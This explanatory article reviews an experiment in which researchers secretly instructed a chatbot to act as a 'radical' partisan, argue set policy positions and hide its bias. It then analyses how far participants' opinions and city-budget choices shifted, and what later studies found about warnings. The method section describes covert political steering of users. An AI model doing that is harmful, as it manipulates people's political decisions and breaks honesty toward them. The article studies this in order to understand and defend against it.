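# The University of Washington experiment on politically biased chatbots and users' political decisions

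## What the study asked and how it was run

A team led from the University of Washington reported in 2024 that Americans tended to shift their answers towards one party's side when they discussed politics with a chatbot that researchers had secretly instructed to take that side. The shift also appeared in supporters of the opposite party.

The chatbot ran on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to reply to whatever a user types. The 299 participants, all self-declared Democrats or Republicans, talked with it about little-known policies and how to divide a city's spare money. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

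### The question and its precedents

Researchers had repeatedly documented political leanings in language models, and a Washington Post test has since found clear leanings in many popular chatbots (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). Much less was known about how these leanings affect users. Earlier experiments had mostly shown people fixed text written by a model, often about invented or impersonal cases on which people had no convictions. Studies of autocomplete suggestions, in which users do interact with the model, had given mixed results. Fisher and colleagues knew of no experiment in which people talked freely with a politically biased model and then made a political decision.

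The outcome of such an experiment was not obvious in advance. People tend to treat language models as authoritative and objective, but surveys also show widespread distrust of them. Psychological research going back to the 1970s suggests that partisans keep their beliefs when a brief encounter challenges them.

Research on slanted news gave some reason to expect an effect. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan studied the haphazard spread of the conservative Fox News Channel across American cable systems after its launch in October 1996. Neighbouring towns got the channel in different years, and by 2000 about a fifth of the 9,256 towns in the data had it. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than in towns without the channel. Voting trends in the two groups had not diverged in the elections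 before the channel existed, which makes it hard to argue that cable companies simply added Fox News where voters were already turning Republican.

The estimate of the channel's persuasiveness depends on who counts as a viewer. Fox News won over 3 to 8 per cent of its non-Republican viewers under a broad definition and 11 to 28 per cent under a strict one. Fisher and colleagues cite only the lower range. A television channel can influence its audience for months or years, so the Fox News result is weak evidence of what a few minutes with a chatbot would do.

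The closest precedent with a language model was an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant, running on the older model GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The team had set it up to argue either for or against social media. The posts moved towards the assistant's side by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5).

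That figure is for the posts, though, and the assistant had supplied part of their wording. When the same participants later answered a survey question about social media, the effect was less than half as large, at about d = 0.2. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45 per cent called social media good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Few participants thought the suggestions were lopsided, including only 30 per cent of those whose own view the assistant contradicted.

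Fisher and colleagues first planned their sample around the effect size of d = 0.5, which was generous for a study of opinions, given the survey result. That figure came from research on an autocomplete tool on social media, which they judged too different from a chatbot on political topics for the number to be reliable. They therefore ran a pilot with 30 people and simulated the experiment at various sample sizes. They settled on 150 people per party, which they calculated would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-to-small effect.

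### Authors and publication

Jillian Fisher, a doctoral student in statistics and computer science at the University of Washington, is the first of nine authors. The two senior authors, Katharina Reinecke and Yulia Tsvetkov, are computer scientists at the same university. The others include Jennifer Pan, a professor of communication at Stanford. They posted the first version on 8 October 2024 under the title *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* and later changed "AI" to "LLMs". The team presented the paper in Vienna on 28 July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a main venue for research on language models, and the association published it in that year's proceedings.

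### Participants, assignment and concealment

The team recruited 150 Republicans and 150 Democrats, all adult US citizens, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers dropped one Democrat who had typed nonsense to the chatbot, which left 299 people with a mean age of 39, about half of them women. The study excluded independents by design, and people who sign up for paid online studies are not a cross-section of American voters, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

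Each participant did two tasks, in random order, and talked to the same kind of model in both. The researchers randomly assigned 111 people to the control model, which was instructed to answer as a neutral citizen, 95 to the liberal-biased model and 93 to the conservative-biased model. Because they analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, each comparison with the control has roughly 50 people per group, which is enough to detect a sizeable shift but not to measure it precisely.

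The three groups were similar in age, sex and education, but their household incomes differed by more than chance would readily explain. In the liberal-biased group, 31 per cent reported incomes between $25,000 and $49,999, compared with 10 per cent in the conservative-biased group. Fisher and colleagues reran the analysis with each demographic characteristic included and found no significant change in the results.

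Participants knew they would be talking to an AI language model, but not that it might be biased. In the consent form, the researchers told them that the study would take about 12 minutes and that some aspects of it were being withheld because knowing them could affect the results. Afterwards the team explained the deception and offered to delete the data of anyone who objected, with no loss of pay. Nobody in the main study asked for this. The university's ethics board had exempted the experiment from full review as a "benign behavioral intervention".

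### The Topic Opinion Task

In the first task, participants rated a policy, asked the chatbot about it and rated it again. Each person did this for one policy that conservatives usually support and one that liberals usually support, each drawn at random from a pair.

| Policy | What it is | Statement to rate | Usual supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant marriage | A marriage licence that requires counselling beforehand and restricts the grounds for divorce; three states offer it | All states should offer it | Conservatives |
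| Unilateralism | Acting alone in foreign affairs, without regard to other states' interests or support | The United States should take this approach | Conservatives |
| Lacey Act of 1900 | A conservation law that penalises illegal trade in wildlife and plants | The law should stay | Liberals |
| Multifamily zoning | Setting aside areas of a city for buildings with several homes | Laws should expand it | Liberals |

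The researchers chose obscure policies because people with firm opinions tend to interpret new information in ways that protect those opinions, and the team wanted to limit this effect. They also wanted to imitate a common use of chatbots, which is to look up something unfamiliar. As intended, most participants reported no prior knowledge of the topics: 71 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans for the conservative-supported ones, and 75 and 66 per cent for the liberal-supported ones. The task therefore provides little evidence about issues on which voters have already made up their minds, such as abortion or immigration.

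Participants could type whatever they liked, but had to send between 3 and 20 messages per conversation. Across both tasks they averaged about 5, and nobody reached 20.

Before the conversation, participants rated their agreement on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know enough to say". The researchers scored the six points from −3 to 3, leaving 0 for "I don't know enough to say". They removed that option after the conversation, so participants had to either agree or disagree. The outcome is the pre-post change, which is the second score minus the first, with signs set so that a negative change is always a move in the liberal direction and a positive change a move in the conservative direction.

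One Republican's conversation with the conservative-biased model shows how the scoring works. The participant at first agreed with expanding multifamily zoning (2 on the scale), but moved to "strongly disagree" (−3) after the chatbot brought up overcrowding, traffic and falling property values. Because liberals usually support this policy, the five-point drop in agreement counts as +5, close to the maximum of 6.

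Because the "don't know" option was later removed, anyone who chose it at the start had to register a change of at least one point, whichever model they talked to. The comparison with the control group accounts for this, because people in that group lost the option too. But a "change" in this task is sometimes a first opinion rather than a reversal of an old one.

### The Budget Allocation Task

In the second task, which the researchers adapted from exercises used to study group negotiation, participants imagined that they were the mayor of their city and divided leftover funds among public safety, veteran services, school education and welfare. Drawing on opinion surveys and press reports, the researchers treated public safety and veterans as the conservative priorities and education and welfare as the liberal ones. These labels are rough, since plenty of liberals want to fund veteran services.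 But participants had to allocate exactly 100 per cent of the funds, so giving more to one service meant giving less to another, and the task measured which services they put first.

Each participant entered an initial split, which went straight to the chatbot, and the chatbot replied with advice. The participant discussed it with the chatbot, again for 3 to 20 messages, and then submitted a final split. The on-screen instructions stressed that the final split should represent the participant's own opinion. One Democrat initially gave each service 25 per cent and, after talking to the liberal-biased model, gave 35 to education, 35 to welfare, 20 to veterans and 10 to public safety. The changes were +10, +10, −5 and −15 percentage points.

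The chatbot's role in the Topic Opinion Task was to inform, and a participant could in principle take facts from it and ignore its slant. In the Budget Allocation Task, its role was to advise participants on a proposal they had already made.

### How the researchers biased the models

All three versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. The researchers placed a hidden instruction before every message a participant sent, telling the model to respond as a "radical right US Republican", a "radical left US Democrat" or a "neutral US citizen". They did not retrain the model.

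The researchers also told the biased models which position to take. For example, they explicitly told the liberal-biased model to oppose covenant marriage. In the budget task, they told the conservative-biased model to support more money for public safety and veterans, and the liberal-biased model to support more for education and welfare.

Other parts of the instruction were meant to hide the bias. The biased models could not use words such as "Republican" or "liberal", and no version could speak in the first person. Replies had to be short. In the budget task, the models also had to avoid exact percentages, so the chatbot could argue for more spending on veterans but could not give the participant a figure to copy. The team tried several wordings, compared the answers by hand, and preferred "radical" to "far" because it had a strong effect and disguised the slant better.

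The control model also had a hidden instruction. In the Topic Opinion Task the researchers told it to feel neutral about the policy, and in the budget task they gave it no services to favour. The experiment therefore compares a partisan character with a neutral one, and neither is the model as OpenAI released it. The university's press release, *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025), at one point calls the control a "base model", which could suggest ChatGPT as the public used it. Using a neutral chatbot as the control has an advantage over the writing-assistant experiment, where the comparison group had no assistant. Everyone here talked to a chatbot, so a difference between the groups reflects the researchers' instructions to it.

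To check that the characters worked, the team gave each model the Political Compass Test, a 62-item online questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social scale. The liberal-biased model scored as liberal on both scales and the conservative-biased model as conservative on both. The control model scored near the centre and declined to take a stance on 76 per cent of the items, compared with 6 per cent for the conservative-biased model and none for the liberal-biased one. The questionnaire measures general political outlook and does not cover the four policies or the city budget. For those, the researchers relied on the explicit instructions and their own reading of sample answers.

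The experiment therefore tests strong, deliberate bias. The researchers told the chatbot to act as an extreme partisan, and specified which side it should take and how it should avoid revealing its bias. Anyone who runs a chatbot could write such an instruction in a few lines. An ordinary chatbot is usually less biased and has not been told which policy to oppose. Fisher and colleagues caution that using one model and one set of instructions limits how far the findings apply to other chatbots and other degrees of bias.

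## How far opinions and budgets moved

Participants did not shift towards the chatbot's side in every combination of party, model and topic. The budget results are stronger than the opinion results.

### Opinions on the four policies

A participant's pre-post change in opinion can be any whole number from −6 to 6, but a step from −3 to −2 may not mean as much as a step from 0 to 1. Fisher and colleagues therefore used ordinal logistic regression, a method that relies only on the order of the values. It estimates how much the odds of a change above any given point on the scale differ between people who talked to a biased model and people who talked to the control model. The researchers ran the analysis separately for Democrats and Republicans, and for each type of policy. In its standard form the model is:

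log [P(Y > k) / P(Y ≤ k)] = aₖ + b₁L + b₂C

Y is the participant's change in opinion and k is any point on the scale. L is 1 for people who talked to the liberal-biased model, C is 1 for people who talked to the conservative-biased model, and each is 0 for everyone else. Both are 0 in the control group, so aₖ describes that group. b₁ and b₂ are the coefficients in the table below. For both the coefficients and the changes in opinion, negative is liberal and positive is conservative.

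| Policies | Participants | Biased model | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative-supported | Democrats | Liberal | −0.85 | 0.02 |
| Conservative-supported | Democrats | Conservative | 0.98 | 0.007 |
| Conservative-supported | Republicans | Liberal | −0.79 | 0.03 |
| Conservative-supported | Republicans | Conservative | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Liberal-supported | Democrats | Liberal | 0.01 | 0.98 |
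| Liberal-supported | Democrats | Conservative | 1.44 | <0.001 |
| Liberal-supported | Republicans | Liberal | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Liberal-supported | Republicans | Conservative | 1.42 | <0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the biased model had the same effect as the control. The researchers called a result significant if its p-value was below 0.05. Five of the eight results were significant, all of them shifts in the direction of the model's bias.

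Raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient turns it into an odds ratio. For Democrats who discussed a conservative-supported policy with the conservative-biased model, the coefficient of 0.98 means that their odds of a change above any given point were about 2.7 times those of Democrats in the control group. If half of the control group was above some point, about 73 per cent of the conservative-model group would be. The largest coefficient, 1.44, gives an odds ratio of about 4.2, and the share would then be 81 per cent.

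These estimates are rough because each group had only about 50 people. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.3 to 5.4 for the first ratio and 2.0 to 8.8 for the second. Odds ratios also don't measure how far people moved, since a ratio of 2.7 could come from many people moving one point or fewer people moving several. The conversion to odds ratios assumes that the regression used the logit form, as the name "ordinal logistic regression" implies. The researchers used a probit form, which is based on the normal curve, when they planned the sample size, and probit coefficients don't convert into odds ratios in this way.

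### Where the biased models made no clear difference

Republicans who discussed covenant marriage or unilateralism with the conservative-biased model ended up with opinions much like those of Republicans in the control group. The liberal-biased model had no detectable effect on either party's opinions about the Lacey Act or multifamily zoning. Fisher and colleagues attribute all of this to a ceiling effect, in which people whose views are already near the end of a scale have little room to move further.

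The Republicans' result is easy to explain, since conservatives usually support those two policies anyway. On the liberal-supported policies, supporters of both parties moved towards the liberal side even after talking to the control model, which the researchers had not expected. People who talked to the liberal-biased model therefore had to move even further to differ from the control group.

The researchers suggest that partisans often rely on politicians to tell them which side of an issue is theirs, and that nobody had done so for policies this obscure. Each policy also has more than one aspect, and a conservative might like the Lacey Act's criminal penalties, for example. Removing the "I don't know enough to say" option probably also contributed, because a neutral description of a law against wildlife trafficking gives people who have to take a side little reason to oppose it.

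The pilot results fit the ceiling explanation, though they come from far too few people to settle anything. Five Republicans discussed a liberal-supported policy with the control model, and their final opinions averaged 2.2 in favour on a scale that ends at 3. The three who talked to the liberal-biased model averaged 2.0. However, the researchers describe opinions in the main study's control group as only moderately liberal, which should have left some room for the liberal-biased model to move opinions further. They also proposed the explanation after seeing the results. A better test would use policies on which people who talk to a neutral chatbot end up near the middle.

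The two largest coefficients, 1.44 and 1.42, measure the difference between people who talked to the conservative-biased model and a control group that had moved in the liberal direction. They are therefore poor evidence that a conservative chatbot persuades people better than a liberal one.

Comparing the two biased models with each other avoids this problem. On the conservative-supported policies, the gap between their coefficients is 1.83 for Democrats and 0.98 for Republicans. On the liberal-supported policies, it is 1.43 and 1.22. All four gaps are in the expected direction and correspond to odds ratios between about 2.7 and 6.2. So even where the liberal-biased model shifted opinions no more than the control did, opinions still differed depending on which biased model a person talked to. However, Fisher and colleagues tested each biased model only against the control and give no p-values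 for these gaps.

### People with no prior knowledge

The researchers repeated the opinion analysis using only participants who had reported no prior knowledge of the policy. Shifts in this group would suggest that a biased chatbot can shape new opinions as well as change existing ones. Fisher and colleagues write in the main text of the first version that the results "remain unchanged", but their appendix shows that the liberal-biased model's effect on Republicans was no longer significant for the conservative-supported policies (p = 0.09).

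The effect grew slightly, with the coefficient going from −0.79 to −0.88, but the estimate became less precise because only about 80 Republicans remained across the three groups. Calling the effect "unchanged" is therefore fair as to its size but misleading about the evidence for it. The other four significant results stayed significant.

The appendix also has a result that fits the ceiling explanation less well. Among people with no prior knowledge of the policies, the liberal-biased model's coefficients on the liberal-supported policies were −0.58 for Democrats and −0.64 for Republicans. Both are in the expected direction, whereas the full sample showed no effect. Neither is significant (p = 0.23 and 0.20), so this could be due to chance, but people new to these policies may have had room to change their opinions.

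### The city budget

In the Budget Allocation Task, the size of the shifts is clearest among people who got advice from the opposite side. The table gives their average change from before the advice to after it, in percentage points, with the 95 per cent intervals that Fisher and colleagues first published in 2024. The final version of the paper has the same averages but intervals about ten times as wide. The p-values are for the comparison with the control group.

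| Service | Democrats, conservative-biased model | p-value | Republicans, liberal-biased model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | +3.0 (2.8 to 3.2) | 0.13 | −6.6 (−6.8 to −6.4) | <0.01 |
| Veteran services | +5.5 (5.3 to 5.7) | <0.01 | −1.8 (−2.0 to −1.6) | 0.60 |
| Education | −5.7 (−6.0 to −5.3) | <0.01 | +5.0 (4.8 to 5.2) | 0.03 |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−2.7 to −2.5) | 0.08 | +3.4 (3.3 to 3.5) | 0.06 |

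Democrats advised by the conservative-biased model moved 8.5 of their 100 points to public safety and veterans (3.0 + 5.5). Republicans advised by the liberal-biased model moved 8.4 points to education and welfare (5.0 + 3.4). A participant who began with an even split between the two pairs of services would have ended at roughly 58 to 42. That is a noticeable change after a few messages, but the budget was imaginary and participants had no voters or unions to answer to.

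The first set of intervals was too narrow to be right. With about 50 people in a group, an interval of −6.0 to −5.3 would mean that individual changes typically differed from the average by little more than one point. People changed their budgets by much more than that, and one participant cut public safety by 15 points. At ten times the width, the interval for the Democrats' education cut would run from roughly −9 to −2. The interval for the Republicans' cut to veteran services now includes zero, which changes one conclusion. The p-values did not change between the versions.

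The totals of 8.5 and 8.4 points are changes from each person's first budget, not differences from the control group. Some of the change might have happened after a conversation with any chatbot, since discussing a budget can lead people to revise it. To isolate the effect of the bias, the researchers first used an analysis of variance, which checks whether the average changes in the three groups differ by more than chance would explain. They ran one for each combination of service and party, and all eight were significant at p < 0.01. They then used Dunnett's test to compare each biased model with the control.

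That makes 16 comparisons, of which 12 are significant at p < 0.05. The four that are not are:

- Democrats' funding for public safety after advice from the conservative-biased model (p = 0.13)
- Democrats' funding for welfare after advice from the conservative-biased model (p = 0.08)
- Republicans' funding for veteran services after advice from the liberal-biased model (p = 0.60)
- Republicans' funding for welfare after advice from the liberal-biased model (p = 0.06)

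All four weaker results involve people who got advice from the opposite side. Where the model shared the participant's politics, all eight comparisons are significant. The more surprising claim, that people follow a chatbot from the other side, therefore has less consistent evidence than the claim that they follow one from their own. The weaker results may come from noise, or the control groups may have moved in the same direction, as they did on the liberal-supported policies. The researchers did not report a single test of the total share given to the two conservative or two liberal services, which would have been easier to interpret than four separate tests.

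### How strong the evidence is

Running more tests raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. With eight independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about one in three. When planning the study, Fisher and colleagues used a standard adjustment for this, the Bonferroni correction, which halved the threshold to 0.025 because they would be testing two biased models. They did not apply it to the opinion results they reported. At the lower threshold, the liberal-biased model's effect on Republicans (p = 0.03) would not have counted as significant.

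A correction that covers all eight opinion tests is stricter. In the Holm method, one puts the p-values in order and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by eight, the next with 0.05 divided by seven, and so on until one fails. Applied to the published figures, it goes as follows:

1. The two results for the conservative-biased model on the liberal-supported policies, one for each party, have p-values below 0.001. They easily pass the first two thresholds, 0.006 and 0.007.
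2. The conservative-biased model's effect on Democrats on the conservative-supported policies (p = 0.007) passes the third threshold, 0.0083.
3. The liberal-biased model's effect on Democrats (p = 0.02) fails the fourth threshold, 0.01, and the procedure stops there.

Three of the five significant results survive, all for the conservative-biased model. One passes only narrowly, and a later version of the paper misprints its p-value as 0.07 in the running text. The published test statistic, t = 2.71, corresponds to p = 0.007.

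After the correction, the evidence that Republicans followed the liberal-biased model comes mainly from the budget task. The model may still have changed opinions. Its two coefficients on the conservative-supported policies, −0.85 and −0.79, are similar and in the expected direction, and a sample this small would often miss a real effect of that size.

The budget results are more robust. When the researchers reran the eight analyses of variance with participants' knowledge of AI included, seven p-values for the choice of model were below 0.001 and the other was 0.004, so all eight would survive a Bonferroni correction. These tests establish that the three versions of the chatbot led to different budgets in both parties, but not that each biased model differed from the control. Dunnett's test corrects for comparing two biased models with one control, but not for testing four services. After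 a Holm correction across the four services, only the cut to public safety remains significant for Republicans who talked to the liberal-biased model.

Fisher and colleagues do not mention a preregistration, a public, dated plan of the analysis filed before data collection. Without one, readers cannot check which tests the researchers had settled on in advance. The sample-size calculation gives only a partial idea, and it differs from the final analysis in its outcome as well as its correction. It used people's opinions after the conversation, while the reported analysis used the change from before to after. Both are reasonable, and measuring change accounts for people's starting points. Still, having a choice of outcomes and thresholds is a reason to put less weight on results such as p = 0.03 and more on those below 0.001.

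### What "regardless of party" means

In *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views*, Fisher says that people were more likely to mirror the model's bias "regardless of initial partisanship". This is true in the sense that people in both parties moved towards the model with the opposing bias. Democrats moved towards the conservative-biased model in both tasks. Republicans moved towards the liberal-biased model in the budget task and, though the evidence is weaker, on the conservative-supported policies.

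The press release also states that people from both parties leaned further left after talking to the liberal-biased model. That claim does not hold for opinions on the Lacey Act and multifamily zoning when they are compared with the control group's.

The researchers analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, so "regardless of party" does not mean that the two parties moved equally. Testing that would have required analysing them together and estimating an interaction effect, here the difference between the parties in how much the same model moved them. Comparing which results are significant in each party is no substitute. On the conservative-supported policies, the conservative-biased model's effect was significant for Democrats (0.98) and not for Republicans (0.19), but the published figures imply that a gap this large between the parties would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the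 time if the true effects were equal.

It is also unclear whether people moved more when the chatbot shared their politics. Fisher and colleagues say in their discussion that these people shifted even more strongly, but they report in their results that the largest average budget changes were among people whose chatbot took the opposite side. The opinion coefficients show no consistent pattern, and the researchers did not test the difference. In a later experiment with chatbots that argued for a presidential candidate, one side did move more than the other. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, while Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*.

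## AI knowledge, noticing the bias, and what the conversations show

Fisher and colleagues also looked for things that might protect people from a biased chatbot. They concluded that knowing about AI helped slightly and that noticing the bias did not. Both conclusions have much weaker support than the main results, because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but did not randomise AI knowledge or noticing. They measured both by asking participants about themselves after both tasks.

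### AI knowledge

Participants rated how much they knew about AI models compared with the general public. The researchers classed those who chose "I know more than most" or "I know a lot" as more knowledgeable, a group of 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans. The researchers did not test what participants actually knew, and several conversations with a chatbot may have changed how participants rated themselves.

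The team then added this rating to the analyses. In the opinion task, it made a significant difference in only one of four cases, Democrats' opinions on the conservative-supported policies (coefficient −0.79, p = 0.01). The other three coefficients were −0.32, −0.01 and 0.14, with p-values from 0.27 to 0.97. In the budget task, none of the eight results was significant at the usual threshold. The closest were Democrats' funding of veteran services (p = 0.09) and Republicans' funding of public safety (p = 0.08).

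That is one significant result in twelve tests. If AI knowledge had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 46 per cent.

There is a bigger problem, which is that the −0.79 does not measure protection. Fisher and colleagues entered knowledge as a control variable, meaning that they added a single term to the earlier formula:

log [P(Y > k) / P(Y ≤ k)] = aₖ + b₁L + b₂C + b₃K

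K is 1 for people in the more knowledgeable group and 0 for everyone else. The new coefficient, b₃, is the difference between more and less knowledgeable people who talked to the same version of the chatbot. Using a single b₃ means assuming that this difference is the same for all three versions. The table below shows sums of the published coefficients for Democrats on the conservative-supported policies, with a less knowledgeable Democrat who talked to the control model set at zero.

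| Version of the chatbot | Less AI knowledge | More AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal-biased | −0.88 | −1.67 |
| Control | 0 | −0.79 |
| Conservative-biased | 1.03 | 0.24 |

In every row, the more knowledgeable group is 0.79 further towards the liberal side, even after talking to the control model, which had no bias to resist. In the top row, this means the more knowledgeable Democrats moved further in the direction of the chatbot's bias. So although 0.24 is much closer to zero than 1.03 in the bottom row, that difference isn't good evidence that knowledge protected people.

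The effect of the bias is the difference between a biased model and the control model within one column. For the conservative-biased model, that difference is 1.03 in both columns (on the right, from −0.79 to 0.24). The formula forces the differences to match across columns, so the three numbers on the right cannot be closer together than those on the left, as they would be if knowledge protected people.

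The researchers would have needed interaction terms to test whether knowing more about AI protects people from a model's bias. These terms let each biased model have a different effect on more knowledgeable people. The published tables include none. In the first version of the paper, Fisher and colleagues describe adding one coefficient for knowledge and testing whether it was significant.

The coefficients for the biased models hardly changed when the team controlled for AI knowledge, going from −0.85 to −0.88 and from 0.98 to 1.03. This isn't evidence against protection either, because random assignment should spread knowledgeable people fairly evenly across the three versions. Controlling for knowledge should therefore make little difference, whether or not it protects anyone.

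An interaction test would probably have been inconclusive anyway, because there were only 49 Democrats with more AI knowledge, or about 16 per version of the chatbot. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that even if knowledge had eliminated the conservative-biased model's effect, the test would have detected this only about a quarter of the time.

Democrats who rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI moved in a more liberal direction on covenant marriage and unilateralism, whichever chatbot they had. This may have nothing to do with AI. They were about six years younger on average than other Democrats (34 versus 40), and younger Democrats may like covenant marriage less once they learn what it is. Among Republicans, 62 per cent of those who rated themselves as knowledgeable had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35 per cent of the others.

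The two near-significant budget results have the same weakness and are even harder to interpret. More knowledgeable people may have changed their budgets differently on average, but the p-values don't show in which direction.

### The proposal for AI education

Fisher and colleagues became more cautious about this finding between versions. In the first abstract, they wrote that knowledge about AI "could lessen the impact of the bias". In the later one, they wrote only that it was "weakly correlated" with a smaller impact. They also added that the finding is correlational, that the groups were small and that the result should be treated as a hypothesis for further research. These caveats are right, but none covers the missing interaction. In the heading above the results, they still write that AI knowledge "reduces the effect of bias".

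On this basis the team recommends teaching people about AI. They argue that anyone can bias a model by writing an instruction, and that malicious actors can do this with freely available models whatever large companies do to their own. Users would keep their knowledge of AI whichever model they used. As Fisher told the technology news site GeekWire, "regardless of how biased the model is or isn't, you're protecting yourself". She said the team's next study would be about AI education.

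The argument makes sense, though the experiment barely supports it. Other researchers have since tested education directly. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 Americans either to a tutorial of about 15 minutes, in which they played a language model in training, or to a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked them to donate to charity, tried to get money from them without a good cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42 per cent lower in the tutorial group, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain, with an interval from 4 to 65 per cent.

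The tutorial also raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but these ratings did not predict who resisted the chatbot (p = 0.72). This is a reason to doubt that self-rated knowledge shows who is protected, even if some kinds of teaching work. None of the tasks was political. The tutorial also reduced persuasion by both the honest charity and the swindler.

### Noticing the bias

At the end of the study, participants said whether they felt the AI models had been "biased in any way". Of those who had talked to a biased model, 54 per cent answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes", and the share was the same in both parties. Counts in the appendix imply that about 15 per cent of the control group (17 of 111 people) gave one of those answers. People could evidently tell the difference to some extent, but nearly half of those whose chatbot played a "radical" partisan did not think it was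 biased.

The first version of the paper has higher figures, 64 per cent for Democrats and 67 per cent for Republicans. These match the share of all participants who judged their chatbot correctly, including people in the control group who rightly saw no bias. The later version has the better measure of how many people noticed the bias.

Fisher and colleagues found no significant effect of noticing the bias in either task, and they suggest that people who noticed it were influenced about as much as people who did not. But they again used a single coefficient for both liberal and conservative chatbots, which could hide an effect. If noticing halved a chatbot's influence, people who noticed a liberal bias would move less far in the liberal direction, which would push the coefficient up. People who noticed a conservative bias would move less far in the conservative direction, which would push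 it down. The two changes would largely cancel out, leaving an estimate near zero even though noticing had reduced the influence of both chatbots.

Noticing the bias is also a post-treatment variable, meaning that it happens after people have used the chatbot and partly because of it. For example, a Democrat who already dislikes covenant marriage and hears a chatbot defend it is more likely than others to find the chatbot biased. She is also more likely to keep her opinion, even if noticing does nothing to protect her. Someone the chatbot has persuaded may come to think it was fair. Random assignment made the groups comparable before the conversations, but splitting them by what people noticed afterwards undoes this. The resulting error can make noticing look more or less protective than it is.

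The researchers acknowledge this problem and say they included the analysis because earlier studies of media bias had done the same. They also warn that the sample may have been too small to detect an effect. Another difficulty is that one question covered both tasks, and someone who recognised the bias only during the second task could not have used that knowledge in the first.

### What happens when researchers warn people first

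A better approach is to tell a randomly chosen group about the bias before the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this with 2,144 Americans in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Each participant held a view that most economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1 and instructed to stay truthful, then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation.

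Some Republican participants first read that the model's training data leaned left, and some Democrats first read that it leaned right. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, and true facts about his political ties.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (95 per cent interval 16 to 40). Most of the effect remained even though participants had just read that the chatbot was biased against their side. Those who read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more, so they seem to have resisted by engaging with the chatbot rather than ignoring it.

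This is compatible with the null result in the Washington experiment. A 28 per cent cut in an opinion coefficient of about 1 would be roughly 0.3. For Democrats on the conservative-supported policies, the uncertainty around the coefficient for noticing is about 0.7 in either direction, based on the published figures. Fisher and colleagues could therefore easily have missed an effect of that size, even without the cancelling problem.

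The two studies also measured different things. DiGiuseppe and Robison estimated the effect of a warning, given before the conversation, that named the side the model favours. Fisher and colleagues compared people who said afterwards that they had sensed some bias with people who had not. Vague suspicion may have little effect. In their preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison report that telling another group that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts made almost no difference (0.03 points).

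However, a general warning can work if it is about persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, these warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent (interval 37 to 60). One experiment covered housing density and zoning reform, which is close to one of the Washington topics. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

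In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found a similar pattern among 1,500 British adults. A chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 when it had no label and by 13.1 points when a prominent label identified it as AI. When the researchers also disclosed its instructions and persuasive aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The label probably didn't reduce the shift because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Participants in the Washington experiment knew this too, but they had no information about the hidden instruction.

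These three experiments are the best evidence for the education proposal, and they suggest that knowing what a chatbot may be trying to do matters more than knowing how it works. But in all three, researchers gave people the information right before or during a conversation with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A lesson at school months earlier might have a weaker effect.

Warnings don't always help, either. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (March 2026, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*) describes two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about social issues using a biased autocomplete tool. Their attitudes moved towards the tool's position, and warning them before or after they used it did not reduce the shift. The tool influenced people more than reading the same suggestions as fixed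 text did, which suggests that the influence came partly from writing the tool's views into their own posts. A warning may protect people less from this influence than from a chatbot's open argument.

### How people talked to the chatbot

Participants used the chatbot differently in the two tasks. In the Topic Opinion Task, 80.7 per cent of conversations opened with a question such as "What is covenant marriage?", and people often then asked about advantages and disadvantages. Only about 6 per cent asked what the chatbot thought. In the Budget Allocation Task, 48 per cent asked for its opinion and 20 per cent asked for facts. One of the researchers counted these by hand.

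The stronger results in the budget task don't show that people follow advice more readily than information, because the tasks differed in too many other ways. In the budget task, the chatbot gave its advice before anyone asked, and participants could shift a few percentage points without giving up a position.

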